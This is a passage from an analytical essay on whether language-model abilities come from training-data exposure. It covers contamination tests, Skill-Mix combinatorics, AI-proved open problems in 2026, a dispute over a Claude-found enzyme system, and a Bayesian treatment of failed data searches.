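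For example, a model trained on the recursive function in Olmo 3's data may not have a low loss on the MBPP sentence about flattening a nested list. The test could correctly show that the sentence was absent from the training data, even though the model had been trained on the exercise. The test also checks only one text at a time.

Fu and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on detecting contamination and identified eight kinds of assumption behind the methods. They tested three of these assumptions and found that methods based on them could do about as badly as guessing on pretraining data. Some methods in the review don't need token probabilities. For example, a tester can give the model the beginning of a test item and see whether it produces the rest word for word. Models don't memorise most of their training data, so failing to complete the item is little evidence that it was absent. Completing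 it doesn't prove that it was present either, since models in the deletion experiments completed many passages that had been removed from their data.

Another method tests a whole benchmark at once. If a model wasn't trained on the benchmark file, it should usually assign the published order of the items no higher probability than a random order. A clearly higher probability for the published order is good evidence that the file was in the training data. However, the method can't detect training on the same items scattered across many web pages, or on reworded versions of them. Some researchers instead ask the model whether it recognises an experiment, but the result depends on what the model can report about its own training.

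### Newly written tests

A test item written after the developer finished collecting training data can't be in that data, so a tester can rule out exact copies without searching for them. The tester needs to know the cut-off date for every stage of training, though, and a published cut-off may apply only to the pretraining text.

Rogers and Luccioni argue that researchers have no good way to compare tests with training data beyond trivial exact matches, so a newly written test item may be too similar to something in the data to count as new. People who write test items also normally know how to solve them, unlike people who pose open mathematical problems, and they probably learned the method from material that a model could have read too.

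Repetition of this kind is common even in small datasets. Lewis and colleagues (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, examined three collections of factual questions, each divided into a training set and a test set. They counted a test question as a duplicate if the training set contained a paraphrase with the same answer. Because an automatic search would have made too many errors in both directions, three expert annotators read similar questions from the training set and marked the paraphrases. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reproduces the results:

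| Dataset | Test questions with a paraphrase in the training set | Test questions whose answer occurs in the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 32.5% | 63.6% |
| TriviaQA | 33.6% | 71.7% |
| WebQuestions | 27.5% | 57.9% |

In Natural Questions, each duplicated test question had 2.8 paraphrases on average. The figures for paraphrases are minimums, since the annotators could only mark questions they were shown. A language model's training data is also far larger than these datasets, so a new question would have far more chances to match an old one. But the training and test questions in these datasets came from the same sources, so they were more alike than a carefully written new test and a web corpus would be.

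A dispute about GPT-4 shows how hard it is to interpret success on new test items. In 2023, Bubeck et al. at Microsoft tested whether GPT-4 had a theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or know. According to Rogers and Luccioni, the Microsoft team wrote new test cases, checked them against public web data and tried altered versions. The team concluded that GPT-4 had "a very advanced theory of mind". Sap et al. and Shapira et al. reached the opposite conclusion later that year.

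Rewording a test item doesn't make its pattern new, as the Sally-Anne test of false-belief understanding shows. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the question is where Sally will look when she returns. Psychologists have used and discussed this story for decades. If a researcher replaces the marble with a phone and the basket with a drawer, a web search for the new wording will find nothing, but the structure is the same and the right answer is still the place where Sally left the object. A model might have learned this pattern from the many published versions.

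The negative results don't show what GPT-4 had learned from, either. A model that passes one set of stories and fails another may have memorised a pattern, or may have an ability that works only some of the time. Neither side could inspect GPT-4's training data. Language models have also improved greatly since 2023, so these scores no longer describe the leading models.

New test items can enter a model's training data without ever appearing on the public web, where a search could find them. Rogers and Luccioni point out that thousands of researchers had sent their hardest test cases to OpenAI's models through its API. Until the spring of 2023, OpenAI could by default train on what they sent.

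Testers can also compare scores on old and new items. Rogers and Luccioni cite a 2023 study in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 did better on older benchmarks than on newly released ones. Contamination would produce this gap, but newer benchmarks are also often harder, so the comparison is convincing only if the items are equally difficult. Even then, equal scores would show only that the model had no advantage on the old items, because it might have learned to solve both old and new items from the same exercises in its training data.

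### Invented languages

Researchers can make a test less familiar by inventing its rules as well as its wording. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) asked models to write in made-up languages. They set out to refute a strong version of the 2021 description of language models as "stochastic parrots", in which a model's output depends only on superficial patterns, such as which words tend to occur together. They therefore designed rules whose correct results would be very unlikely based on such patterns alone.

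The models tested were GPT-4o, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 3. Qwen 3 was run both with and without its step-by-step reasoning mode. Llama 3 was a base model, meaning it had not gone through post-training. Each model answered each prompt 50 times. The prompts described the rules in English and gave no examples of correct output.

One group of prompts used letter pairs that are rare in English, such as "qw" and "jx". The first prompt asked for an ordinary story. The second listed the rare pairs but still asked for an ordinary English story. The third presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. The table gives the median share of the output's letter pairs that were on the list, after the researchers removed explanations and other extra text.

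| Model | Ordinary story | Pairs listed, English story | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo 2 | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen 3 with reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |

Including the pairs in the prompt had little effect by itself, so these models were not just repeating what was in it. Llama 3 hardly used the pairs even when prompted for them.

In the second group, the models had to add an irrelevant verb beside each main verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". In a stricter version, the added verb had to be completely unrelated to the main verb. All five set-ups produced some double verbs, and in each set-up the two verbs were less similar in meaning under the stricter version.

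The third group consisted of translations with a single answer key. The harder one had about 17 rules and used only digits and punctuation in its answer. The prompt spelled out the digits as words, so that the model couldn't copy any characters from it. "Her mother's cat was happy" becomes `354075608095!`, as follows:

| English | Code | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| her | 354 | 3 is a pronoun, 5 makes it female, 4 makes it possessive |
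| (space) | 0 | 0 separates words |
| mother's | 756 | 7 is a father, 5 makes it a mother, 6 makes it possessive |
| (space) | 0 | |
| cat | 8 | |
| (space) | 0 | |
| was happy | 95! | 9 is "to be", 5 makes it past, ! adds a positive emotion |

Qwen 3 with reasoning was by far the best at this. Its answers had a median similarity of 0.65 to the correct one, where 1 is an exact match, and a few were exactly right. The median was 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0 for OLMo 2 and Llama 3. All five models did better than random strings on an easier translation that used letters.

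#### The search for the rules

Zimmerman and colleagues used infini-gram to search eight corpora for 19 strings. Two were general phrases, and the other 17 came from the rules and answers or paraphrased them. Sixteen of these 17 had no matches in any corpus. The other, a paraphrase of the rule that 0 separates words, had up to four matches per corpus. The matching pages they examined were about a file format for embroidery patterns and about email links on web pages.

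They also checked whether word sequences in the corpora would predict the right continuation of a translation. In 12 versions of this check, the most likely next token was part of the correct answer only once. They still write that their checks "cannot prove the absence of exposure" and that verifying absence rigorously would be a substantial research project in its own right.

The eight corpora searched contain less distinct text than their number suggests. Two of them, the data for OLMo 2 and for a related model called OLMoE, are nearly the same. For example, the phrase "natural language processing" occurs 2,078,696 times in one and 2,078,497 times in the other. Another corpus is a small held-out part of the Pile.

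A bigger limitation is that the best evidence of absence and the best performance come from different models. OLMo 2 is the only model tested whose training data is among the corpora searched, and it showed no detectable success on the digit translation. Qwen 3 sometimes got the translation exactly right, but its training data is undisclosed. The researchers also developed their rules in conversations with ChatGPT and DeepSeek. They report that ChatGPT seemed to recall fragments of the project weeks later, although a product that stores past conversations could do this without further training.

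Even so, the models are very unlikely to have memorised the answers. The digit code is arbitrary, so nobody else would have had a reason to write that string, and the search found no sign of it. The search is much weaker evidence that the data lacked equivalents or other examples of the task. One of the two general searches, for "conlang" (short for constructed language) or "constructed language", found about 421,000 matches in OLMo 2's data. Those pages probably include many that explain how to build words from parts, and other pages contain ciphers and grammar exercises. Because the prompt supplied the rules of each language, the models needed only to have learned how to apply stated rules. A search for the particular rules can't show that they had no practice at this.

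### Counting possible combinations

Some tests have so many possible items that no training data could contain them all. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers, more than ten million for every token in Olmo 3's main pretraining stage. A model that correctly adds two such numbers chosen at random has almost certainly not seen that sum before, but the result doesn't show whether it has seen other sums.

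*Skill-Mix*, a 2023 test by Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, applies the same reasoning to writing. They listed 101 language skills, such as metaphor and red herring (an irrelevant point that distracts from the question), and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and duelling. The test picks k skills and one topic at random and asks the model for a passage of at most k − 1 sentences that shows all the skills. With five skills, the number of possible tasks is

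(101 × 100 × 99 × 98 × 97 / 120) × 100 ≈ 7.9 billion

The number of combinations alone doesn't show that any of them is missing from the training data, because training corpora can also be very large. Yu and colleagues put the size of RedPajama, a public corpus, at up to 50 billion sentences. The argument also depends on the skills and topics being rare, so that few passages contain any given combination.

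If a skill appears in a share pₛ of passages, a topic appears in a share pₜ, and all of them occur independently, then the expected number of passages with k particular skills and one particular topic is

pₛᵏ × pₜ × L

where L is the number of passages. Yu and colleagues first removed the 17 commonest skills, which left 84. From RedPajama, they estimated that pₛ is at most 0.0144, pₜ is at most 0.0022 and L is at most 5 × 10¹⁰. They also used their strictest scoring, which gives no credit for a skill if the model mentions it by name.

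| | Five skills | Six skills |
|---|---|---|
| Possible tasks with 84 skills and 100 topics | 3.1 billion | 41 billion |
| Expected passages in the corpus per task | 0.068 | 0.001 |
| Tasks on which GPT-4 got full marks | 12% | 8% |
| Share of those successes that must be new | at least 43% | at least 98% |

The last row follows from the two above it. With 0.068 matching passages per task, at most 6.8% of the tasks have a match in the corpus. Even if GPT-4 succeeded on all of those, they would account for only 6.8 of its 12 percentage points, so the other 5.2 must come from new combinations. Yu and colleagues state the five-skill result more cautiously, as more than a third. They found no similar evidence for any other model they tested.

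#### Testing the assumptions

The success rates come from few cases. Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 combinations of each size. Their description suggests that they obtained the strict scores by discarding the combinations that included a common skill. If so, about 39 combinations of five skills would remain, with about five successes, and about 32 combinations of six skills, with two or three successes. With so few cases, GPT-4's true success rate with five skills could easily be below 6.8%, and the argument would then fail. With six skills, even a true rate of 2% would be about 20 times the share of tasks that the corpus could cover.

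The estimate of pₛ matters even more because the formula raises it to the power of k. With five skills, the argument fails if skills are 12% more common than estimated. With six, it fails only if they are about twice as common, which is a reasonable safety margin but not a huge one for something as hard to measure as how often people use red herrings.

The formula also assumes that skills occur independently, which Yu and colleagues checked only for pairs. Skills probably cluster in real text. A speech or a textbook on rhetoric may use many of them together, and a passage with 12 skills contains 924 combinations of six. For the corpus to cover 8% of the six-skill tasks, about one in every 3,100 passages on the chosen topics would have to use 12 of the 84 skills, with no combination of six repeated. That seems unlikely for passages of a few sentences, so the result for six skills probably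 holds even if skills cluster moderately.

RedPajama is also a stand-in for GPT-4's undisclosed training data. If the real data were ten times as large and otherwise similar, the expected number of matches would rise to 0.68 per task with five skills and 0.01 with six. With five skills, that is far above GPT-4's success rate, so the result would no longer show that any of the successes were new. With six skills, most of the successes would still have to be new.

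Grading is a smaller concern. GPT-4 graded its own answers, and Yu and colleagues noticed that models tend to favour answers from their own family. But LLaMA-2, the other grader, gave higher marks overall. Under the ordinary scoring, it gave GPT-4 full marks on 63% of the five-skill tasks, while GPT-4 gave itself full marks on 36%. Human graders disagreed too much to set a firm standard.

The six-skill result is therefore fairly good evidence that GPT-4 could write passages with combinations of skills and topics that were not in its data, but it isn't evidence that the ability emerged without exposure. Yu and colleagues chose skills that have Wikipedia entries or listings so that every model would have read about them. By their estimates, the corpus also contains thousands of passages that combine a typical pair of skills on a given topic, and hundreds that combine a typical set of three.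 A model could have learned from these passages how to fit several skills into a short text.

Models may also get better at combining skills with practice. Yu and colleagues report preliminary signs that fine-tuning on examples of such passages raises scores somewhat. A follow-up, *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), fine-tuned models on passages with one, two or three skills and tested them with up to five, including skills left out of the fine-tuning. Leaving a skill out of fine-tuning separates practice at combining skills from practice with that skill, but the model may still have read many examples of it during pretraining.

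## Solved open problems as evidence that the answer was absent

The writer of a new test question usually knows the answer, but nobody knows the answer to an open mathematical problem. If a model solves one, its training data can't have contained the solution. This argument requires no access to the data, so outsiders can apply it to the leading models. In each case, the argument depends on whether the problem was really open.

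### Three proofs from 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture is about puzzles with many variables, each of which takes one of k values. Each constraint links two variables, so that the value of one determines the value of the other. The conjecture states that, for large enough k, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which almost all the constraints can hold at once from puzzles in which hardly any can. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) that many experts had doubted the conjecture.

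On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about two similar formulas. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n × n matrix, both are sums of n! products, but the determinant has a shortcut that needs only polynomially many additions and multiplications. The proofs show that the permanent has no such shortcut. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that Anthropic's proof gives a minimum of

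2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3)))

operations, where Ω hides a constant factor. Any polynomial nᶜ equals 2^(c log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually exceeds c log n for every fixed c.

OpenAI also settled how quickly computers can multiply large matrices. The school method takes about n³ steps for two n × n matrices, and researchers had been lowering the exponent since the 1960s. OpenAI's October release included a method with an exponent of 9/4, and in November the company proved that no method can do better. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues were often extremely confident that the true exponent was 2, so a model that repeated the prevailing opinion in its training data would have been wrong.

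The proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture and VP ≠ VNP come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Specialists had worked on all three problems for decades and would almost certainly have heard of an earlier published solution. We can therefore be confident that the solutions were absent from the training data, even though nobody outside the companies has searched it. This argument doesn't apply to models trained later, which could learn the proofs from the published papers.

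### Problems that someone had already solved

The argument is weaker for obscure problems. Thomas Bloom's website collects problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and lists a problem as open when its contributors don't know of a solution. In October 2025, it listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open. Sawhney and Sellke (2025), in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, used GPT-5 to search the literature and found published solutions to ten problems that the website hadn't marked as solved. They explain that the problems and their solutions are scattered across many sources, so mathematicians can forget that someone solved a problem decades ago.

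Some problems that AI systems proved also turned out to have been solved already. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several Erdős problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that one of these problems, number 397, had already appeared in China's 2012 team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. A search for Erdős's name would not have found it. Google's Gemini found an even less visible solution, to problem 1089, in a passing remark in a 1981 paper whose author had apparently not noticed its significance.

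The mathematician Terence Tao started a public wiki that tracks AI contributions to the Erdős problems. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (July 2026) gives two counts for each of its categories. The table shows the categories in which people contributed little to the solution.

| Relation to earlier literature | Lower count | Higher count |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has found comparable work | 57 | 61 |
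| Someone found comparable work afterwards | 24 | 25 |
| Comparable work was known beforehand | 37 | 38 |

By the lower counts, 81 AI solutions had no known counterpart in earlier work when they appeared, and people later found one for 24 of them, or 30%. The higher counts give 29%. The true share is probably higher, because a literature search can miss things just as a search of training data can. If the people checking found 80% of the existing counterparts, six of the 57 unmatched solutions also have one, and if they found only half, 24 of them do.

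Such solutions are also hard to classify. Google DeepMind used Aletheia, an AI system that writes and revises proofs, to look for solutions to about 700 Erdős problems. *From Solvers to Research* counts five seemingly new solutions and eight already in the literature, while *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) counts four and nine.

Problem 728 is better evidence that the answer was absent. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls it the first Erdős problem that an AI system solved on its own with no earlier solution found. A forum member known as KoishiChan, who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, looked for one here and found none. That record makes the failed search more informative, though the write-up acknowledges that an earlier solution could still exist.

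Finding an earlier solution removes the reason for thinking that the solution was absent from the training data, but it does not prove that the model learned from it. The training data may not have included that paper, or the model may have been trained on it without retaining the solution. A system with web access could also have found the paper while working on the problem, in which case the solution came from its input, not its training. For problem 397, exposure during training seems likely, because competition problems and their solutions are common on the web.

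### A dispute over an unpublished finding

Someone may also have found an answer without publishing it. A dispute over one of Anthropic's biology results shows how hard this is to check.

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that its Claude models had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria, with "only high-level direction from our scientists". The system includes a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Next to its gene is a row of regularly repeated DNA, somewhat like the repeats in CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. Anthropic doesn't yet know what the system does.

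Zhang (张, 2026) describes the search in *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统*, a report for the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. About 950 Claude agents worked for 21 hours and narrowed nearly 200,000 reverse transcriptases to about 3,500 candidates, then to 20. One agent noticed the repeats while looking at the DNA beside an unusual enzyme. It compared the enzyme with known families, counted the repeats and searched the literature, then reported the system as new.

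Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched its work, according to a New York Times story that The Irish Times reprinted as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) adds details from the same story. Mestre first came across the enzymes in 2022, and his team nicknamed them "jumbotrons" because they occur in unusually large viruses called jumbo phages. The team had known about the repeats for more than a year but published nothing. It regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on what the team shared.

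Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its molecular biology team could not access them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. In *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Hunt (2026) reported for CNN that Mestre considered the two findings essentially the same. Mestre did not accuse the company of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had played a larger part in guiding the search than Anthropic suggested.

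In Anthropic's technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues offer some evidence that Claude did not need to remember the finding. They report that transcripts of the search show Claude examining the DNA and recognising the repeats, and they identified signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. The repeats were in the database Claude was searching, so it could have found them without having read about them. But a model that had read about these enzymes might have been more inclined to look at the DNA beside them or to think the repeats worth reporting, and a transcript might not show that.

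If Anthropic's reply is accurate, the team's conversations were not in the training data. The finding could have entered it another way, such as through a talk or a grant summary. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told the New York Times that "many of us know about these systems", so the knowledge may have spread beyond Copenhagen. The agent's literature search could not have found unpublished work. Only Anthropic can search the training data. It could look for "jumbotron" near "reverse transcriptase", since the nickname alone would mostly return pages about stadium screens. Finding a document that used neither term would require a search by meaning.

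The dispute also shows that a finding can be absent from the training data without being new. If Anthropic is right about the data, Claude found the repeats independently, but the Copenhagen team had found them first.

Mathematicians have unpublished results too. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone result of their own as rumours of OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture spread in September. Someone is much less likely to have kept quiet about a complete proof of such a famous conjecture, since publishing it would have made their career.

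### Whether the key idea was absent

The idea that solves a problem may have been in the training data even when the answer was absent. We mostly have to rely on specialists to judge whether an idea is new.

The strongest evidence of a new idea comes from the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Proofs in this area often use a code, which rewrites a value as a much longer string so that a test can detect errors by reading only a few positions. In messages that Aaronson published, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for many years, wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". She added that it was neither the long code nor the short code, both of which specialists already knew.

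Moshkovitz is well placed to recognise a known code, but she wrote this on the evening of the release, when apparently nobody had yet understood the proof. She called the paper nearly impossible to read without AI help. She also thought there might be another proof using the more natural half-space code. Her view is good evidence that the construction was new to her field, but a closer reading could still reveal a precedent.

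The proofs of VP ≠ VNP rely more on known techniques. Fortnow writes that Anthropic's proof uses a variant of Strassen's asymptotic spectrum, an existing algebraic theory, to split the problem into two cases. A rank argument handles one and diagonalization the other. Diagonalization, which Georg Cantor used in the 19th century, constructs something that differs from every item on a list in at least one place. Aaronson, in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), calls it "the oldest trick in the book", but describes the step before it, a kind of compression, as highly nontrivial. His first impression was that the two companies' proofs use similar techniques. Neither uses geometric complexity theory, a research programme mathematicians had developed for this problem. The new part may therefore be the compression step or the way the proofs combine these techniques.

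An idea that is new to a problem can also be well known elsewhere. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) called the result innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Those ideas had long been in textbooks, so a model could easily have learned them, but the training data probably didn't connect them to this problem.

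Such cases make specialists' judgements hard to use as evidence of absence. A specialist who has never seen an idea is relying on their own memory, which is least reliable for other fields. Searching the training data would also be difficult, because the same idea can appear in different notation and under another name.

In some cases, mathematicians can prove that a known technique isn't enough. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, gives the example of P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Some proofs would still work if every program got instant answers to some fixed set of questions. These proofs are said to relativize, and they cannot settle P versus NP. If such barriers ruled out every known technique, any proof would have to contain a new idea, and nobody would need to search the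 training data for it. But each barrier rules out only certain techniques, and a proof may get around it by combining known ones. Three weeks before the proofs of VP ≠ VNP, Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that he still believed P versus NP needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own.

Requiring a new idea is also a high standard for people. Gasarch (2026), in *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*, guesses that 99% of all theorems use known mathematics, in response to the objection that AI solves only problems for which the necessary mathematics is known. Most mathematicians who prove a theorem combine things they have read about, and we still say that they solved the problem.

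### Whether the ability to prove theorems was absent

A model's solution to an open problem is no evidence that it learned to prove theorems without exposure to proofs. Of the four things that might be absent from training data, only the exact solution and its equivalents must have been absent if the problem was open. The data could still have contained other examples of the task and wider evidence for it. Mathematical papers and textbooks contain millions of proofs, and it would be very surprising if OpenAI and Anthropic had left such texts out of their training data.

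The proofs themselves also suggest that a model had seen relevant material. Moshkovitz complained that the paper on the Unique Games Conjecture mentions much previous work without explaining why it applies. A model must have read about that work, either in training or while writing the proof. The Lean versions are written in a programming language whose vocabulary and rules people invented, so a model can only have learned it from examples or documentation.

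Models may also have practised proving theorems in reinforcement learning, because a program like Lean can check proofs automatically and reward the correct ones. In the experiments with artificial arithmetic problems, reinforcement learning helped small models solve problems longer than any in their pretraining data. Something similar may explain how a model trained on human proofs can find a new one. Testing whether a model could learn to prove theorems without seeing any proofs would require counterfactual retraining.

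## Whether emergence can be claimed without proof of absence

When a model proves an open conjecture, we can be confident that its training data lacked the proof, but not that they lacked everything that helped. Rogers and Luccioni argue that this gap undermines every claim of emergence without exposure. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To prove that a property is emergent in this sense, someone must show that the training data contained no evidence that could have been the basis for the model's outputs.
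2. If a company keeps its data secret, outsiders cannot show this.
3. If the data are public, researchers still lack a method for relating a model's output to the amount and kinds of evidence in the data.
4. Therefore, nobody has established that any such property exists.

In their conclusion, Rogers and Luccioni allow that emergent properties may exist but call them "only a hypothesis (if not wishful thinking)". They also find it strange to prefer emergence as an explanation of a model's performance when the model could have learned from its training data.

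### How the premises hold up in 2026

The standard of proof in the first premise is stricter than the definition requires. Rogers and Luccioni define a property as emergent if the model had no training data "for that property", which could mean no examples of it, but they ask for proof that the data contained no evidence of any kind. Misra and Mahowald's models roughly fit the definition, because they learned something about the construction in "a beautiful five days" from data with almost no examples of it. But they fail the standard of proof, because they relied on phrases such as "a few days".

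The second premise mostly holds. Developers can search their own data, as Google's researchers did for PaLM, and outsiders can sometimes rule out particular content without searching. If a problem was still open when a model was trained, the training data can't have included a published solution. Skill-Mix has so many possible tasks that some of its combinations of skills were probably new to the model. In both cases, the model may still have trained on similar tasks.

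The third premise is now the most outdated. Since Rogers and Luccioni wrote, researchers have used influence estimates and counterfactual retraining to link models' outputs to particular kinds of evidence in the training data. In a September 2025 lecture, Rogers (2025) still said that no methodology existed for analysing supporting evidence "beyond the obvious memorization", even for open models. That claim was too strong by then, although the methods work best on small models and simple tasks.

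No method can show that nothing in trillions of tokens helped, though. Researchers can only search for what they can describe, and in the experiments on subliminal learning, even lists of numbers changed a model's behaviour. The conclusion therefore holds if "no evidence" means none at all. If it means no worked examples, researchers can test the claim, and in a few controlled experiments they have come close to confirming it.

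Rogers and Luccioni also have some positive evidence that abilities come from data. Bommasani and colleagues used few-shot learning as their example of an ability that nobody trained for. Lu and colleagues (2023) attributed nearly all the supposedly emergent abilities they studied to few-shot learning, and Chan and colleagues (2022) found that few-shot learning depends on the structure of the training sequences. If both are right, many of these abilities depend on properties of the data that no search for examples would reveal.

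### Emergence with scale also depends on the data

Many researchers who call an ability emergent would say that the argument doesn't concern them, because they mean that the ability emerges with scale, and it can do so even if the data contain examples of it. Wei adds that the trainer never explicitly specifies such abilities, since the model only learns to predict the next word. That describes the training objective, and it is true however many examples of the ability the data contain.

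The reply is that the size at which an ability appears depends on exposure. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. The two main tests were MMLU and GSM8K. The researchers described accuracy A by

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where C is the amount of computation in pretraining, r is the accuracy of random guessing, and c is the point of emergence, below which more computation brings no improvement. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models over older ones trained with the same computation.

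That advantage was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Around November 2023, developers began describing practices that prepare a model for such tests, such as adding instruction examples to the pretraining data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore gave every model the same preparation. They fine-tuned the models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The advantage then fell to half a percentage point on each test, which was not statistically significant.

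To see how practice affects emergence, they tested only the older models, at several stages of fine-tuning. The table shows the results for MMLU. The last column is R² for a straight line fitted to accuracy against the logarithm of computation. A value near 1 means that accuracy rises steadily, so the accuracy of small models can be used to predict that of large ones well.

| Practice questions | Point of emergence (operations in pretraining) | R² of a straight line |
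|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.63 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 0.80 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 0.91 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.95 |

After training on 64,000 questions, the ability appeared in models with about a twenty-third of the pretraining computation. In terms of the Pythia models, the point of emergence moved from the 6.9-billion-parameter model to the 410-million-parameter one. GSM8K showed a similar pattern. In these figures, emergence mostly moves to smaller models and becomes less abrupt, although the paper describes it as gradually disappearing.

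Some of the apparent emergence was skill at multiple-choice questions. MMLU normally lists four answers and asks the model to pick one. When the researchers instead compared the probability the model assigned to each answer as a continuation of the question, the newer models' advantage fell from 6.8 points to 0.8. ARC-Challenge, the school science test, normally uses this second format, and newer models had no advantage on it. When the researchers rewrote it as multiple choice, newer models led by 12 points. The newer models were apparently just better at multiple-choice tests and didn't know more science.

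The choice of metric doesn't explain the jump on MMLU. The improvement was still sharp under the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had suggested and which gives partial credit for the probability a model assigns to the right answer.

These experiments don't make scale irrelevant. A large model that can answer such questions without the extra practice has learned more from its pretraining than a small one that needs it. But smaller models that seem to lack an ability may only have had too little practice to show it, and papers that report such a lack rarely state how much practice each model had.

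The study also suggests a way to estimate exposure without access to the data. Fine-tuning raised the older models' scores a lot and the newer models' scores much less, probably because the newer models had already been trained on similar tasks. A small gain from fine-tuning could therefore be a sign of earlier exposure, but it could also mean that the model learned the skill in some other way.

### Distance from the training data

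Another objection is that a standard that no ability can meet is useless. If some training text always helped, no ability would ever count as emergent, and we would learn nothing about a particular model by calling its abilities non-emergent.

Rogers raises the difficulty in a lecture by asking whether GPT-3's ability to translate between English and French would be emergent if the training data had contained no word lists, no translated word lists, no parallel texts, or no French at all. Each condition leaves the model with less to learn from. Translating without training on parallel texts would be impressive, and translating into a language absent from the data would be nearly impossible.

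It is therefore more informative to ask how much the test differs from the closest useful material in the data. Many researchers may already mean something like this by emergence. In the same lecture, Rogers presented a survey of 220 researchers and doctoral students in language processing. Most associated emergence with generalisation, the ability to handle cases unlike those in training, and most said they didn't believe that language models have emergent properties.

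The distance between a test problem and the training data is easy to measure when the data is artificial. Zhang and colleagues knew that their models had trained on problems with at most ten operations before reinforcement learning, so they could count the operations in the problems the models solved afterward. Ordinary text has no agreed measure of distance, because comparing wording or embeddings doesn't reliably show whether two problems need the same method. Even so, it would be more informative than just calling the ability emergent to report the closest material found, how thorough the search was and, if retraining without that material is affordable, how much of the ability remains.

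Another objection is that "it was in the training data" is also unproved until someone finds the material. Rogers and Luccioni treat exposure as the default explanation. This view has some support, since searches have found Bengali translations in PaLM's data and equivalents of every MBPP exercise in Olmo 3's. But people tend to search when they already suspect that something is there, so these cases may not be typical. Finding a text also doesn't show that the model learned the ability from it, as Ruis and colleagues' results on arithmetic suggest.

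### How much a failed search changes the odds

Neither side needs proof to make progress, because a search that finds nothing still changes how likely exposure is. Let q be the probability of exposure before the search, and r the probability that the search would detect exposure if it had occurred. If the search doesn't produce false alarms, Bayes' rule gives the probability of exposure after an empty result:

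q(1 − r) / (q(1 − r) + 1 − q)

Suppose the probability that the capability was in the training data starts at 50%. If a search finds nothing, the probability falls to 0.4675 / 0.9675, or about 48%, if the search detects 6.5% of cases, and to 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%, if it detects 90%. The table also covers two other starting probabilities.

| Probability before the search | After a search that detects 6.5% | After a search that detects 90% |
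|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 1% |
| 50% | 48% | 9% |
| 95% | 95% | 66% |

The 6.5% is the share of confirmed CodeForces duplicates that GPT-4's string-matching rule would have removed from Olmo 3's data. It stands in for the rate at which the rule detects exposure, which nobody has measured. The true rate could be higher, because a problem may have several duplicates and finding one is enough. If there were ten, each with an independent 6.5% chance of being found, the search would find at least one 49% of the time, and finding none would lower a 50% probability of exposure to 34%. The true rate could also be far lower, because the same rule would have removed only 0.27% of the MBPP duplicates and would almost never detect a tutorial that teaches the method in other words. The 90% is hypothetical, since nobody has shown that a search of a full pretraining corpus detects that much.

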